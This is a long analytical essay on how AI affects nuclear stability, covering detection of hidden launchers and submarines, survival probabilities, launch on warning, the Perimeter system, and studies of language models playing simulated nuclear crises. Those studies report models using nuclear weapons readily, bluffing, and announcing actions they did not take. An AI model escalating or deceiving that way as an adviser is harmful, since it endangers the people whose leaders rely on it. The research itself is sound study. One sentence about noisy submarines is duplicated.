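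No common fault is publicly known to have affected two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. There is reason to expect fewer such faults than the number of downloads suggests, because armed forces usually adapt a model with their own secret data and give it different photographs and reports. But nobody has much real data on nuclear attacks. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, so states that never shared code could still build in the same mistaken assumption.

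Some shared flaws could even help stability. If a widely used model failed to detect launchers under a certain kind of netting, every state that used the netting would be safer from rivals who relied on the model. The protection would last until one of them found the flaw. That state could then fix its own copy and keep quiet, or warn its rival and thereby reveal which model it uses itself. The choice ought to be easier when a flaw causes false alarms, because a rival's false alarm endangers both states. The incident reporting that RAND suggests would suit such flaws well, and would not require any state to hand over a better program.

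### The same software in different hands

The SIPRI researchers give several reasons why the effect of AI varies between states. A wrong recommendation from AI could do harm sooner in Russia or the United States, which keep missiles on high alert, than in China or India, where people would have more time to find the mistake. In France, Russia and the United States one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a group to agree. A state may hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a neighbour because fallout could drift home, but the short missile flight between them leaves it less time to decide.

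Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

A program that finds missile launchers in satellite images could reassure one pair of rivals and make war more likely between another. If China and India, which both have no-first-use pledges, each used it and saw that the other's launchers were still in their garrisons, each could lower its estimate of q. In Korea, the same program would help the South carry out Kill Chain and would give Kim Jong Un a reason to launch earlier. Even China and India might find the same images alarming during a border war.

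Horowitz suggests that arsenal, geography and posture do not fully explain these differences. He argues that psychology and organisational habits, more than the technology, will determine how people use AI and how that affects nuclear risk. In his theory, people's trust in a technology goes through three periods. At first, they trust it more than it deserves, and automation bias is most likely. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, even while it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance.

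He illustrates overconfidence and distrust with examples from military history. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that wrongly identified friendly aircraft as enemies, and shot some down. In the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. For nuclear forces he considers early overconfidence the more dangerous mistake, but distrust is dangerous too, because officers might ignore a good program that could have exposed a false warning. Training can help, since research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it.

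This theory matters for shared technology because two states can have the same software but different experience with it. The state that built a program may have watched it fail in hundreds of tests. A state that bought or downloaded it might know only the published accuracy figure and trust the program too much. Or it might distrust a foreign product so strongly that it ignores a correct warning.

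Horowitz also predicts that governments with more confidence in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation because they feel more vulnerable. If he is right, the riskiest uses of AI may appear in states with less money for testing and fewer good chips. He adds that authoritarian rulers may welcome automation because it makes them less dependent on soldiers who might disobey.

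Russia fits the prediction poorly, since it has the largest stockpile and yet is developing Poseidon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior, which is plausible but adds another condition to the theory. He writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" at this early stage. He also lists the pace of technical progress among the factors that will decide whether the pessimists are right, so his claim about psychology is best read as one about how people will use whatever AI becomes possible. The premise about arsenal, geography and posture should also include how much the people in each state trust and understand their software.

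### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

Scholars also compare AI itself to nuclear weapons, which people often confuse with the separate question of how AI affects nuclear weapons. Mutual vulnerability literally describes two states with submarines full of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the idea for a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Evidence about missiles cannot settle whether the proposal is right.

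Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that the nuclear analogy can provide a vocabulary for rivalry, warnings from past failures and examples of ambitious plans, even where the technologies differ. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that left American chip controls in place.

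The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is most misleading for predicting how AI will spread or how governments could control it. Nuclear weapons have few uses and governments controlled their development from the start, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies lead much of the work. Governments also still disagree about the dangers of AI, while the destruction of Hiroshima gave them common evidence of what a nuclear weapon does.

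AI models also differ greatly from nuclear material in that they can be copied. A country that exports enriched uranium has less of it afterwards, and the buyer can use up what it receives. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, still has them, and so does everyone who downloaded them. Hatz reports that researchers who favour controlling chips much as governments control uranium acknowledge that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. Limits on chips can still slow a rival's training of the next model, but they cannot remove a model that its armed forces already have.

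## How AI that finds hidden forces affects arsenals of different sizes

Nuclear-armed states put missiles on trucks and submarines to keep attackers from finding and destroying them. AI that reliably found these weapons would weaken a state's ability to retaliate, even if nobody misread a warning or misjudged a rival. Smaller arsenals would be more vulnerable, since a state with 400 hidden launchers could lose far more of them than a state with 12 and still be able to retaliate.

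### Hunting a missile launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to observe the area it is in, recognise it among other vehicles, follow it, pass its position to a weapon, and hit it before it drives away. AI helps most with recognising launchers and somewhat with following them.

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that over land these conditions hold for about 30 per cent of hours. Using weather records for 2021, they found that cameras could have seen four American submarine and bomber bases at the same time in less than 1 per cent of the year's hours. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but an attacker needs many of them. On the US Congressional Budget Office's 2007 figures, watching an area 75 per cent of the time would take 88 large satellites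 at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground, so replacing one large satellite would take about 100 of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated a radar satellite system for tracking launchers and estimated that it would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He thought cheap countermeasures would probably defeat it anyway.

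Software has improved most at recognition, and it can examine far more images than any team of analysts could. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reported an accuracy of 95 per cent or more, but its targets were passenger planes and construction vehicles, which nobody was trying to hide. Launchers are also rare. If 60 of them are driving among 100,000 lorries, a program that finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lorries will report 57 launchers and 5,000 lorries.

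Combining different kinds of data helps the attacker. If it also has radar images and intercepted radio signals, with the same error rates and independent errors, it can count only the vehicles that all three methods flag. That leaves about 13 lorries, but only about 51 launchers, so 9 escape. Real systems combine evidence better than this, but a disarming strike must miss very few launchers to succeed.

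A defender can make its forces much harder to recognize. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel disguised as an ordinary articulated lorry, indistinguishable from hundreds of thousands of others in even the sharpest satellite picture. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, and could save its best deceptions for a war so that the attacker could not train its software on them.

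An attacker that has found a launcher can lose track of it again. According to a sample grant proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, gaps in coverage of tens of minutes let a launcher move tens of kilometres unseen. AI can shorten these gaps by cueing, which means using one sensor's detection to point a sharper sensor at the same spot.

A mobile launcher can move after it is found and before a weapon arrives. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes, and a launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour for half an hour could be anywhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need several nuclear warheads, and perhaps a dozen, for each launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could use many roads or drive off them. Attacking 60 launchers would take 720 warheads at 12 per launcher, or 2,160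 at 36 per launcher, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed.

An attacker could use fewer warheads if it sent new coordinates to missiles in flight, but the United States has avoided this because an enemy might interfere with the signal. Its ballistic warheads also cannot steer after the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. Better software would not remove either limit. Aircraft, drones or missiles based close to the target would shorten the time between finding it and hitting it, so a small country beside its enemy is more exposed than Russia or China.

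If each of the five steps works 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher about 77 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, the attacker needs about 98 per cent success at every step while the enemy tries to make each one fail.

### Hunting a submarine

Light and radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar detects the noise a submarine makes without sending out a pulse. AI could pick out a faint engine from the noise of waves and ships, and combine reports from many sensors. A navy would then have to follow the submarine, since its position is soon out of date. According to CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, submarines have been able to cross large parts of the oceans largely unnoticed because sensors were fixed in place, and underwater drones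 are likely to make them more vulnerable.

Some researchers think AI detection could make the oceans "transparent". In an article published by City St George's, a London university, David Stupples suggests that this could happen by the 2030s, with AI both detecting submarines and predicting their movements. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian assessment by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned that keeping missile submarines hidden "may be insuperable". Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI-run search system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent, but adds that the claims face significant caveats. China also has a programme called Transparent Oceans. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, judged that China has the ambition to challenge American undersea power in this way but not yet the capacity.

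The newest detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), is more sceptical. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects protection to improve faster than the threat, because a navy can use the same sensors and drones to protect its own submarines. Warmer seas may also help submarines hide, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that sonar detection ranges are shrinking in most areas.

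The sharpest disagreement is about satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects them to search the oceans, using radar to detect submarines' wakes and lasers to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran's figures cast doubt on the radar method. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, and missile submarines on patrol have strong reason to stay slow and deep.

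Sanchez has the better evidence, but his conclusion covers missile submarines that are "currently survivable". It is less reassuring for a state whose submarines are noisy or have to pass through narrow straits. Cote (2019) wrote that geography partly determines how a state fares undersea.

It is less reassuring for a state whose submarines are noisy or have to pass through narrow straits. Cote (2019) wrote that "to some degree, undersea geography is destiny."

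### How many launchers survive

Let s be the chance that any one launcher survives an attack, and assume for now that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. The chance that none of N launchers survives is then (1 − s)ᴺ. The table uses s = 0.1, which is roughly the chance of survival if every step of the attack works 98 per cent of the time. The launcher counts are illustrative and do not represent particular states.

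| Hidden launchers | None survives | At least one survives | At least three survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 72% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.18% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 400 | Practically zero | Practically certain | Practically certain |

Whether 12 launchers are enough depends on the standard of deterrence. Under first-strike uncertainty, which China long relied on, the possibility that one launcher survives may be enough to deter an attack, and at least one of 12 survives in 72 per cent of cases. American planners usually want assured retaliation. If that requires at least three survivors, a force of 12 meets the standard in only 11 per cent of cases, and a force of 60 in 95 per cent.

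Better detection hurts the small force most. If improved software cuts each launcher's chance of surviving an attack, s, from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that at least three launchers survive falls from 75 to 11 per cent for a force of 12, but only from near certainty to 95 per cent for a force of 60. When s is 0.1, the attacker has a 28 per cent chance of destroying all 12 launchers. To have the same chance of destroying all 60, it would have to reduce s to about 0.02, and for a force of 400 to about 0.003.

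Missile defences widen the difference between small and large arsenals. If each launcher carries one warhead and defences stop half of those fired, the chance that no warhead gets through rises to 54 per cent for 12 launchers, but to less than 5 per cent for 60.

In a crisis, leaders act on their estimate of s, the chance that each launcher survives an attack, and that estimate may be wrong. An attacker who thinks s is 0.02 expects a 78 per cent chance of destroying all 12 launchers. If s is really 0.1, the true chance is 28 per cent.

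For submarines, N is the number of submarines rather than missiles, because sinking a submarine destroys all the missiles on it. Britain may have only one at sea, so its deterrent depends on that submarine having a very high chance of survival, s. If s is 0.99, the chance of losing the deterrent is 1 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for 12 launchers with s = 0.1. But a detection method that cut s to 0.5 would raise Britain's chance of losing its deterrent to 50 per cent.

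### A weakness common to every launcher

The survival of one launcher may not be independent of the survival of the others. They might all use the same radio, and an attacker that learned to recognise its signal could find them all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has discovered such a shared weakness and destroys every launcher, and that otherwise each launcher's chance of survival, s, is 0.1 as before. The chance that none survives is then 35 per cent for 12 launchers and about 10 per cent for both 60 and 400.

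Without the fault, the force of 12 is more than 150 times as likely as the force of 60 to lose every launcher, but with the fault it is only about three and a half times as likely. A force of 400 with the fault is hardly safer than one of 60. AI makes such faults more worrying because machine learning is good at finding patterns that no analyst has noticed, such as drivers' habit of parking near a certain kind of bridge.

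Varying the launchers' radios and hiding places protects the force better here than adding launchers. If the state divides its 60 launchers into two groups of 30 with different radios and hiding places, and each group independently faces a 10 per cent chance of a fault, the chance that no launcher survives falls to about 2 per cent.

### Could a disarming strike work?

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will end mutual assured destruction. They accept that AI could help an attacker find launchers and submarines, disable command networks and improve missile defences. But they think even advanced systems may struggle to find a missile under a bridge, or to coordinate strikes on hundreds of targets at once with no room for error. They also expect rivals to respond with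 countermeasures, as they have throughout the nuclear age. They allow that AI might suddenly improve much faster, and want AI and nuclear experts to talk regularly so that governments notice if it does.

Pimpale's more pessimistic argument is mainly about money. He thinks a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive to attempt, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the side building missiles had no such help, the side building interceptors would win. He adds that accurate, low-yield warheads might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders less horrified at the idea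 of ordering one.

His own figures cast doubt on the factor of ten. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, production takes 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration take the rest. If AI made all research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He expects production and components to become cheaper as well, which is plausible, but a tenfold fall would require nearly all costs to disappear. The argument also depends on the rival staying far behind in AI, but the rival could use AI to design cheaper decoys too.

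This year's war with Iran is the closest thing to a real test of hunting missile launchers. KQ2, an American broadcaster, reported in April that US forces had struck more than 12,300 targets. They and the Israelis had weeks to work and destroyed most of Iran's air defences early on. Even so, The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported in March that a week of heavy bombing had hardly changed the number of launchers left.

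Israel finally counted about 330 of Iran's 470 launchers as destroyed or disabled, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses*. About 100 of those were only trapped behind bombed tunnel entrances. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) explains that American analysts thought about half remained, partly because they still counted buried launchers. By May, the US assessment was that Iran still had roughly 75 per cent of its mobile launchers, according to Israel National News' *Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026).

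Even by the Israeli count, 30 per cent of the launchers survived. With s = 0.3, an attacker would destroy all 12 launchers of a small force in only about 1 per cent of attempts. But the attackers used conventional weapons, and nuclear weapons would have destroyed some of the tunnels and a far larger area around each launcher. None of these reports explains how much AI contributed to the targeting. The campaign is good evidence that hunting launchers remains difficult even for the strongest air forces, but weaker evidence about a nuclear first strike.

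The sceptics have a much stronger case for Russia, and for China with its arsenal at its present size. North Korea and Pakistan are harder to judge, because enemy missiles could reach their launchers within minutes and their forces are small enough for a modest fall in launcher survival to matter.

### What a threatened state can do

A state that fears for its launchers has several possible replies, and some would leave both sides less safe.

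| Reply | What it does for survival | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels, nets, radio silence | Raises s | Little in a crisis, though treaty inspectors find hidden launchers harder to count |
| Decoys | Makes the attacker spend weapons on empty targets | The attacker may build more weapons |
| Sending launchers into the countryside | Raises s once they have left | Crisis stability: it can look like preparation for attack |
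| More launchers and warheads | Raises N | Arms race stability |
| Jamming or destroying satellites | Blinds the attacker | Crisis stability: it can look like the start of a nuclear attack |
| Launch on warning | Fires the missiles before they have to survive | Crisis stability: a false alarm could start a war |

Decoys can protect a small arsenal as well as many more real launchers would. Suppose a state with 12 launchers builds 108 convincing dummies, and an attacker can strike only 100 of the 120 vehicles, destroying 90 per cent of those it strikes. The chance that no real launcher survives falls from 28 per cent to about 3 per cent. Without decoys, the state would need about 34 real launchers for the same protection. A rival worried about its own safety should prefer the dummies to the extra launchers, because dummies can't destroy a city.

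The timing of dispersal matters more than dispersal itself. Launchers already on the move are safer and give nobody a reason to hurry. But Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker who can detect preparations to leave a base may see a last chance to strike before the launchers leave. Routine peacetime patrols would remove some of that pressure, but they would also put nuclear weapons on public roads more often.

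Of the ways a state can respond to AI that finds its hidden forces, building more weapons is the most likely to provoke a rival. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, predicts arms races because a larger arsenal offsets better tracking. The extra weapons also look like a threat, because a rival can't tell from a new launcher whether its owner wants to survive a first strike or carry one out.

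Russia has particular reason to consider attacking satellites. According to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Russian analysts are alarmed by commercial radar satellites, which see through cloud and defeat much of the army's traditional camouflage. Planned American interceptors in space give Moscow a further reason to consider a nuclear weapon in orbit that could destroy many satellites at once. Such an explosion would affect satellites that carry warnings or orders as well as those that search for launchers. Large constellations of small satellites would make warning and communication harder to disable by ordinary means, which is one way the same technology helps both sides.

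The mere fear that a rival's AI can find its nuclear forces can lead a state to respond dangerously. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state worried about its ability to retaliate may adopt launch on warning or automate more of its nuclear forces. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) made the same point about automation. So a government that exaggerates what its AI can find may frighten a rival into these steps without gaining any real ability to disarm it.

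Pimpale adds two replies to the list, sabotage of the leader's AI programme and a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that a leading state would sign such a treaty, because only the weaker side would gain. This overlooks the danger to the leader if its rival adopts launch on warning. The United States would be safer if China could hold its missiles back after an alarm than if it had to launch them within minutes, and that added safety might justify accepting a limit on the satellites that track them.

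## Warning time, automated launch and AI advice in a crisis

A state that fears an enemy could find and destroy its hidden forces may decide to fire at the first report of an attack, or arrange for the launch order to go out even if its leaders are dead. The danger depends on how long the leaders have to check the report and what advice they get in that time.

### How long leaders have

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect the launch within a minute or two, but ground radars detect the warheads only about 15 minutes before they land. Officers then need several minutes to brief the president, and crews need a few more to launch their own missiles. That leaves a president about ten minutes to decide, possibly fewer.

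| Attack | Flight time | What leaders could do before it lands |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes | Compare satellite and radar reports, confer and decide |
| Missile from a submarine near the coast | 10 to 15 minutes | Decide on one or two reports, if officers reach them at once |
| Missile between India and Pakistan, or across Korea | A few minutes | Take shelter |
| Cruise missiles or drones | One hour to several | Consult widely, if anyone has noticed them |

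Launch on warning is designed for the case in the first row. It saves missiles in silos but does not protect the population, because the enemy's warheads are already in the air. Its supporters argue that an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. However, leaders must decide whether to launch before anything has exploded, when the warning could still be wrong.

Neighbouring states can hardly use a launch-on-warning posture. Pakistan could not detect an Indian missile, decide, fit a stored warhead and fire within a few minutes. South Asia therefore avoids the danger of a launch on a mistaken radar report, but the pressure to act comes earlier, when one side sees signs that the other is preparing to fire.

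Delayed retaliation avoids both problems if enough weapons can survive. Each new British prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander who has lost contact with London can spend a long time confirming this before opening the letter. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders advance authority to launch in some circumstances, as the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025). North Korea went further, at least on paper, with a 2022 law that promises an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system.

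### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Relations were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than a month before. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. He later said that an American attack would not begin with a handful of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

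Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he did not, while he said in interviews that he had reported it as a false alarm. It is also uncertain how close the world came to war. If another officer had reported the attack as real, the report would still have had to pass his superiors, and the radars would soon have contradicted it. Petrov was therefore one of several safeguards, though people often call him the man who saved the world.

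Petrov relied on his knowledge of what a sensible American attack would look like, which was not in the satellite data. A program trained only on satellite images would have lacked that knowledge. It might have learned to recognise reflected sunlight, but only if its engineers had already collected examples of it.

Software played a part in another Soviet scare that year. Analysts in Moscow used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and they gave it mostly information that confirmed their suspicions. It is an early case of a program's estimates reflecting its users' fears. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 1990 American intelligence review, write that this bias contributed to the alarm over Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise that November, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some of its forces. Historians still disagree about how frightened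 Soviet leaders were.

### What is established about Perimeter

Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and designers who talked to Western researchers and journalists after the Cold War. According to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose account Schwartz and Horowitz use, someone first had to switch the system on. It then checked radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked its link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

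A person therefore still made the final decision, which is why specialists call Perimeter semi-automatic. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a version with no human in the bunker but did not build it. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that the system still existed. Russia has not published how it works today, whether an officer still makes the final decision, or whether modern AI has been added.

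Perimeter may have made a crisis safer in one respect, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter adversaries, which suggests that it was meant at least partly to reassure Soviet leaders.

### Why a better alarm can be more dangerous

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a debate between optimists and pessimists about AI in warning systems. Optimists argue that software can sift far more data than officers under pressure, and could reduce false alarms and missed attacks. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own Dead Hand because new weapons leave so little time to respond. Pessimists point to the lack of real training data and to automation bias, which might keep an officer from dismissing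 a false alarm, as Petrov did.

Both camps tend to assume that fewer false alarms must make war less likely. The first-strike threshold, the chance of attack above which striking first looks cheaper than waiting, shows that this is not always so. Suppose a program watches a rival's launchers and radio traffic for signs of an imminent attack. In a bad crisis, let 10 of every 10,000 watches end in a real attack, and let the program catch all 10. If it also gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other watches, it will raise about 100 false alarms alongside the 10 true ones. An alarm then means a 9 per cent chance of attack. Better software that cuts the false alarms to 0.1 per cent would give about 10 false and 10 true, so an alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance. (All these figures are invented.)

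If the government's threshold is 0.9, because its rival's forces would survive and retaliate, neither the old alarms nor the new ones justify a first strike, and the better program just cuts false alarms by 90%. If the threshold is 0.2, the old alarms fell below it and officers got used to them, but the new ones exceed it. The government would then have a reason to strike on an alarm that is wrong half the time.

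Having time to check a second source can greatly change the estimated chance of an attack. Suppose a separate source, such as another kind of satellite, detects a real attack 99 times out of 100 and never gives a false alarm. If it shows nothing, the chance of attack falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. AI therefore helps most when it provides this independent check, or when it finishes the first analysis early enough for leaders to get one. In the Chinese researchers' scenario of a 90-second American decision, leaders would have no time for a second check.

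The effect therefore differs by region. The United States and Russia have well-protected submarines, so their thresholds are high and they have some time to compare sources. A better alarm would probably calm that relationship, although launch on warning uses up much of the time. In Korea, where missiles arrive within minutes and South Korea's Kill Chain already rewards speed, the same program could turn a false fear into an attack.

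India and Pakistan fall in between. A false alarm would probably first lead Pakistan to bring warheads out of storage, which takes hours and can be reversed, though India might mistake the movement for the start of an attack. China can wait as long as it keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles. If it moves to launch on warning, it will face the same problem as the United States and Russia, with much less experience of handling it.

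### Would an automated threat frighten anyone?

A government might also automate launch to make its threats more believable. Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether an automated launch system has the same effect on the people it threatens.

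Researchers ran three experiments in Britain. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024, then gave a shorter version to 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. All participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Putin either kept control of the decision or announced that AI would launch the weapon automatically if warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public saw one of these two threats, and MPs saw both in random order.

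Open threats worked better than vague ones. In the first survey, they raised the share of people who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35 to 56 per cent, and lowered support for defying the warning from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added to the effect. When the computer was in charge, the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use was about 12 points higher, and 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11 per cent when he kept control. People also thought an accidental launch was 13 points more likely.

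The second survey was a harder test because the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, instead of Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to defy the threat.

Members of Parliament, however, found the automated threat hardly more believable than the open one. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after the open threat and 39 per cent after the automated one. They did not think automation made accidents significantly more likely either. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the human one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the machine, or may have thought a retreat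 would be easier to explain to voters.

The results give leaders only a weak reason to automate, since the people who would advise a British prime minister hardly changed their estimates. The scenario also favored the threat, because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. That would be hard to confirm in a real crisis, and a threat that might be a bluff has less force. The survey also covered only one country facing one enemy, and its respondents did not have to live with the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz say that the results are not an argument for building such systems.

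### Language models in simulated crises

In a crisis, AI is more likely to be used to give advice than to launch weapons. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and human national-security experts the same simulated confrontation between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. The models tested are now outdated, but the nuclear studies since then have not repeated the comparison's most useful feature, a group of human experts facing the same decisions.

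In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented superpowers in a nuclear crisis. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender through protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose choice had been replaced.

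The models readily used nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. When one side made a nuclear threat or went further, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

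Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. Without a deadline, it used a nuclear weapon in only 17 per cent of games, and was so cautious that it lost all four games against other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike, but predicted that it would not strike, and lost on that turn.

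This is the most worrying result for a crisis adviser, because a short warning creates time pressure. It is less certain than it looks, because Payne explains that the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, which may have produced part of the change. The number of games was also small. The game had a winner, which gave the models reason to treat winning as the goal, and there were no human players, so the models can't be compared with officials under the same rules.

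Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions. Half of the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest are about arms control, stopping other states from getting the bomb, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers used real countries as the state making the decision, shuffled the order of the answers, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses.

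In answers on escalation, these models chose to use a nuclear weapon less than 2 per cent of the time. They chose to threaten nuclear use more often, from 8 per cent of the time for Baidu's ERNIE to 22 per cent for GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They advised states against building nuclear weapons 99 per cent of the time. On arms control, GLM and Gemini chose not to cooperate in about 70 per cent of cases, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 chose to cooperate in more than half. A model that rarely chooses nuclear use in a crisis can therefore still often reject cooperation on arms control, and a government that tested it only on crises would miss this.

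The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

The benchmark has weaknesses that Jensen and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The multiple-choice format leaves out private messages and conditional offers, which matter a great deal in real crises, and there is no human comparison group. In their printed example of a non-proliferation question, the wordings of the mildest and most forceful options appear to be swapped. The mistake may be only in the appendix, but until someone checks the data, the non-proliferation figures deserve less weight than the rest.

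GPT-5.2 appears in both studies and in a third, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the benchmark's escalation answers. In Touchent's scenarios it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs, after he had told it to win a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no means of retaliating. These percentages mostly describe how the model behaves under a particular set of instructions, so a government considering buying it could not treat any of them as a fixed property of the model.

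### One model, several governments

Payne's results give some grounds for suspecting that India and Pakistan, or Russia and the United States, would all get one country's strategic ideas if they consulted similar models. His models discussed escalation ladders and dominance in the manner of the American strategist Herman Kahn, without detailed instruction in his theory. But Payne built the game on Kahn's ladder, and the prompts mentioned "escalation control", so the setup may have prompted this language.

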